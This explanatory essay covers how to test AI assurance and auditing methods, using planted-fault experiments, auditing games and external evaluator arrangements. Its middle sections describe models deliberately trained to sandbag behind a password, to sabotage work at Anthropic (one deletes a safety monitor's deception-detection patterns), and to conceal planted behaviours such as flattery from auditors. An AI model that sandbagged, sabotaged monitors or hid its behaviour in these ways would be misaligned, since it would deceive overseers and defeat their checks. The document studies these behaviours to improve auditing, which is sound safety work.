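Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish safety cases and let outsiders review them. But they conclude, from experience in safety-critical industries, that tests of an opaque model's behaviour can't by themselves justify releasing it when the stakes are high.

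## How to test an assurance method that has no long record

Researchers don't have to wait decades to find out how often a method is wrong about AI. They can design tests, and Graydon and Holloway, who called reliance on an unproven standard an unplanned experiment, also described how to plan one. They discuss four strategies for assessing a software standard:

| Strategy | Example | Strength | Weakness |
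|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the overall effect | Compare how many dangerous defects turn up after release in software built to two different standards | Researchers don't need to know which parts of a standard matter | Accidents are rare, and the two groups of software may differ in other ways |
| Assess the parts | Test whether writing requirements in a formal language prevents mistakes | An experiment can show cause and effect | A technique may work only in combination with others |
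| Test necessary conditions | Check whether different assessors interpret a requirement in the same way | One condition is easier to check than a whole standard | It can reveal problems but can't show that the standard works |
| Check whether past problems were solved | Add a rule about software that responds too late, then see whether late responses become rarer | It concentrates on problems that have actually happened | New technology may fail in new ways |

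The study of two hospital teams tested whether a method's results stay the same when different people use it, which is necessary for the method to be reliable. The trial of compression stockings measured an overall effect.

Graydon and Holloway also compare three ways of collecting the data. Historical records cover far more use than any test before release, but companies keep them differently. One may log every defect, while another logs only those found after its programmers' first round of tests. Surveys can ask about things nobody recorded, but the answers are only opinions. This weakness affects the proposal by Rushby and colleagues to ask certifiers how many of 100 approved systems would ever fail. Experiments with people can separate the effect of a method from the effect of careful developers, but professionals rarely have time to take part, so the tasks tend to be small.

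Graydon and Holloway say that good evidence about a standard will require a mix of these. A method that is new to AI has little history to study, and few people know it well enough to answer a survey, so at first most of the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Tests with planted faults

One such experiment is to put defects into a program on purpose and count how many the inspectors find. The same design works for a whole assurance method:

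1. Researchers collect a set of products, put known faults into some of them and leave the rest alone.
2. Teams who don't know which products have faults apply the method to all of them.
3. The researchers count the misses (faulty products that passed) and the false alarms (sound products that failed).

Slipping known bad parts into a day's work would have exposed the factory inspector who approves every part without looking. If the manager had added 30 bad parts, that inspector would have passed all 30, while the careful inspector would have passed about three.

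The arithmetic is the same as for a product that hasn't failed, with planted faults in place of uses. A team that catches all 29 of 29 planted faults has shown with 95% confidence that the method misses fewer than one in ten. The table gives the number of planted faults needed to support other claims, and the number needed when a team misses one or two.

| Claim about the miss rate | Faults needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
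|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A well-funded group could run the test in the middle row in a few months. The faults have to be different, because a team that can find one misplaced bracket can probably find 29 of them.

A test also needs to count false alarms, since a method that rejects everything never misses a fault. Suppose 10 of 100 products are faulty, and a method misses 10% of the faulty ones and rejects 20% of the good ones. It rejects nine faulty products and 18 good ones, so two-thirds of its alarms are false, and developers may start to ignore its alarms.

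Teams in a test also know that somebody has probably planted a fault. They may look harder than an assessor who hasn't seen a serious fault in years, so the miss rate could be higher in ordinary work than in the test.

### Hidden faults in AI models

AI researchers deliberately train a fault into a model. They call the result a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. They call the search for the fault an *auditing game*. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which four teams examined a model with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its training scored it. Three of the four teams found the aim.

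*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder problem. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could, which might hide a dangerous ability. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, so that a referee could confirm the ability was there. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had harmless oddities that might look suspicious, such as using too many double negatives.

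A "blue team" of about the same size spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, it could also train the models on a few correct answers to see whether their scores jumped. The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Second phase |
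|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the team got only Oak right, and it recommended Cedar as the one model fit for release. In the second phase it got Cedar and Maple right but got Oak wrong, partly because it ran out of time to try the training on hacking tasks. Even in an easier practice game, it had missed one of the two sandbagging models.

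Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates. The game still shows that a competent team can do worse than guessing. In the same game, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Some harmless models improved too, so this is a poor way to detect sandbagging, but a developer can use it to remove sandbagging without knowing whether a model is doing it.

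Anthropic did better in a test of its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. One saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and its supposed fix deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect deception. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the models and got all five right.

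The agent would have failed alone, because its summary and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but they got lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder bad behaviour. The researcher found those examples by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

Catching three out of three saboteurs supports only a weak claim, since a method that misses 63% of saboteurs would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. Treutlein and colleagues also made the test fairly easy on purpose by not training the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and they present the result as evidence about overt sabotage only.

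Human auditors can't repeat a test, because after the first time they know the answer. Much larger tests are possible with AI auditors, which can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported an agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They gave an AI investigator 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and ten guesses per attempt.

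With ordinary chat access, the investigator named the right behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second AI model write varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model not to admit it. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination and 22.2% for the hardest. Every model in the test had a planted behaviour, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. The thousands of attempts covered only 14 behaviours, so the results are much less certain for other behaviours.

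### Are planted faults like natural ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues concede this about their own models. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of it, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues' red team tried to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might, but nobody tries to hide an accidental fault. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might reveal this in its written reasoning, though it might also adapt to the auditors' attempts to expose it.

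Planting faults can also damage the model, which can make a good auditing tool look bad. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked 80 models from a public collection and found that their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. The models also scored about 14% lower than the original on a test of ordinary conversation. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", even when an auditor asked for an explanation. When Wang and colleagues planted the same faults by a gentler method, the models recovered much of what they had lost. One tool for reading a model's internal activity also tended to work better on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

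Wang and colleagues recommend comparing each altered model with the original before using it in a test. The planted fault should appear when intended, general abilities should survive, and the model should otherwise look normal. One remedy is to average the altered model's internal numbers with the original's, which keeps most of the fault and undoes some of the damage. They also plant faults that a model could plausibly pick up by itself, such as a tendency to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis.

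Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing auditors on many kinds of planted fault, because nobody knows which kind is most like the natural faults in future models. A cautious developer would rely on the worst result rather than the average. Developers could also reuse natural faults that they discovered late. For example, OpenAI could ask new auditors to examine the version of GPT-4o that flattered people alongside others that didn't, as long as the auditors couldn't recognise it.

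Even an unrealistic test can be informative when a method fails it. If auditors miss faults that are easier to find than natural ones, they will probably miss natural ones too. Finding easy faults is much weaker evidence that the method works. No version of the test covers faults that nobody has imagined. Neither hospital team, for example, thought of omitted doses. Developers therefore still need a record of what happens in real use.

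### Keeping a record from now on

Older industries went decades without keeping such a record, as Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011. They found it astonishing that engineers still didn't agree on what following IEC 61508 showed about the finished software's reliability. They wanted the profession to collect this knowledge and find ways around the commercial reasons for secrecy.

AI developers could start by writing down predictions before each release. A company might say it is 90% confident that its new model will delete files without permission in fewer than one coding task in 100,000 during its first three months. If it makes five predictions at this confidence level for each of eight models, about 36 of the 40 should come true. If only 28 do, the company is overconfident, because a result that bad would happen by luck less than once in 1,000 times if the predictions were independent.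 Predictions about the same model will often fail together, so the evidence would be weaker than that, but still stronger than a count of eight releases without a disaster. Outsiders should choose some of the questions so that the company can't ask itself only easy ones. A company that releases a model in stages could make new predictions before each stage.

Checking the predictions requires honest counts of what went wrong, and companies must count the same things if their results are to be compared. Developers would have to agree on what an incident is, include near-misses as the nuclear industry does, and report how much their systems were used during the period counted. Graydon and Holloway suggest a trusted broker, who would combine companies' records and remove identifying details before giving them to researchers. This could ease companies' fear that sharing data would help competitors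 or lawyers.

Developers should also repeat the same test on each model generation. Suppose a company plants the same 50 faults in every new model, and its monitors miss two or three of them in one generation and ten in the next. That increase is a clear warning before release. An outside group would need to keep some of the faults secret, because a developer who knows all 50 may end up with monitors that catch little else. If the auditors are AI models, the company should keep an old auditor for comparison, because a better one could hide the fact that the models are getting harder to audit.

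A shared record has begun to form. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Repeating the assessment would let people compare the companies over time.

Old assessments can also mislead people who don't realise that something has changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. It also proposes that auditors look again after a new release or a serious incident, and continuously monitor the parts that change fastest.

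### Assessors inside the companies

Much of this information is confidential, so outsiders can check it only if companies give them access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR now had "employee-like access". The company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, as it could in METR's earlier review of its risk report. It can still require narrow redactions, but METR can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was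 redacted.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. This requirement would seriously weaken a record built from such reviews. If assessors found serious problems in three models out of ten and the company blocked those three reports, the public would see seven reviews, all favourable.

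OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).
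- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models while they train.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, according to terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

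The access is also narrower than at Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that it covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because they show assessors what they have missed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Mowshowitz argues that these terms don't meet that promise, though he approves of the four organisations chosen and is glad the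 programme exists. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Both companies choose their own assessors, who may hesitate to publish something that could lose them their access. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. With a developer's help, such a body could also test the assessors by occasionally including a model with a planted fault among the real ones. If the assessors caught all of the first 29 planted faults, that would be good evidence that they miss fewer than one in ten faults of that kind.
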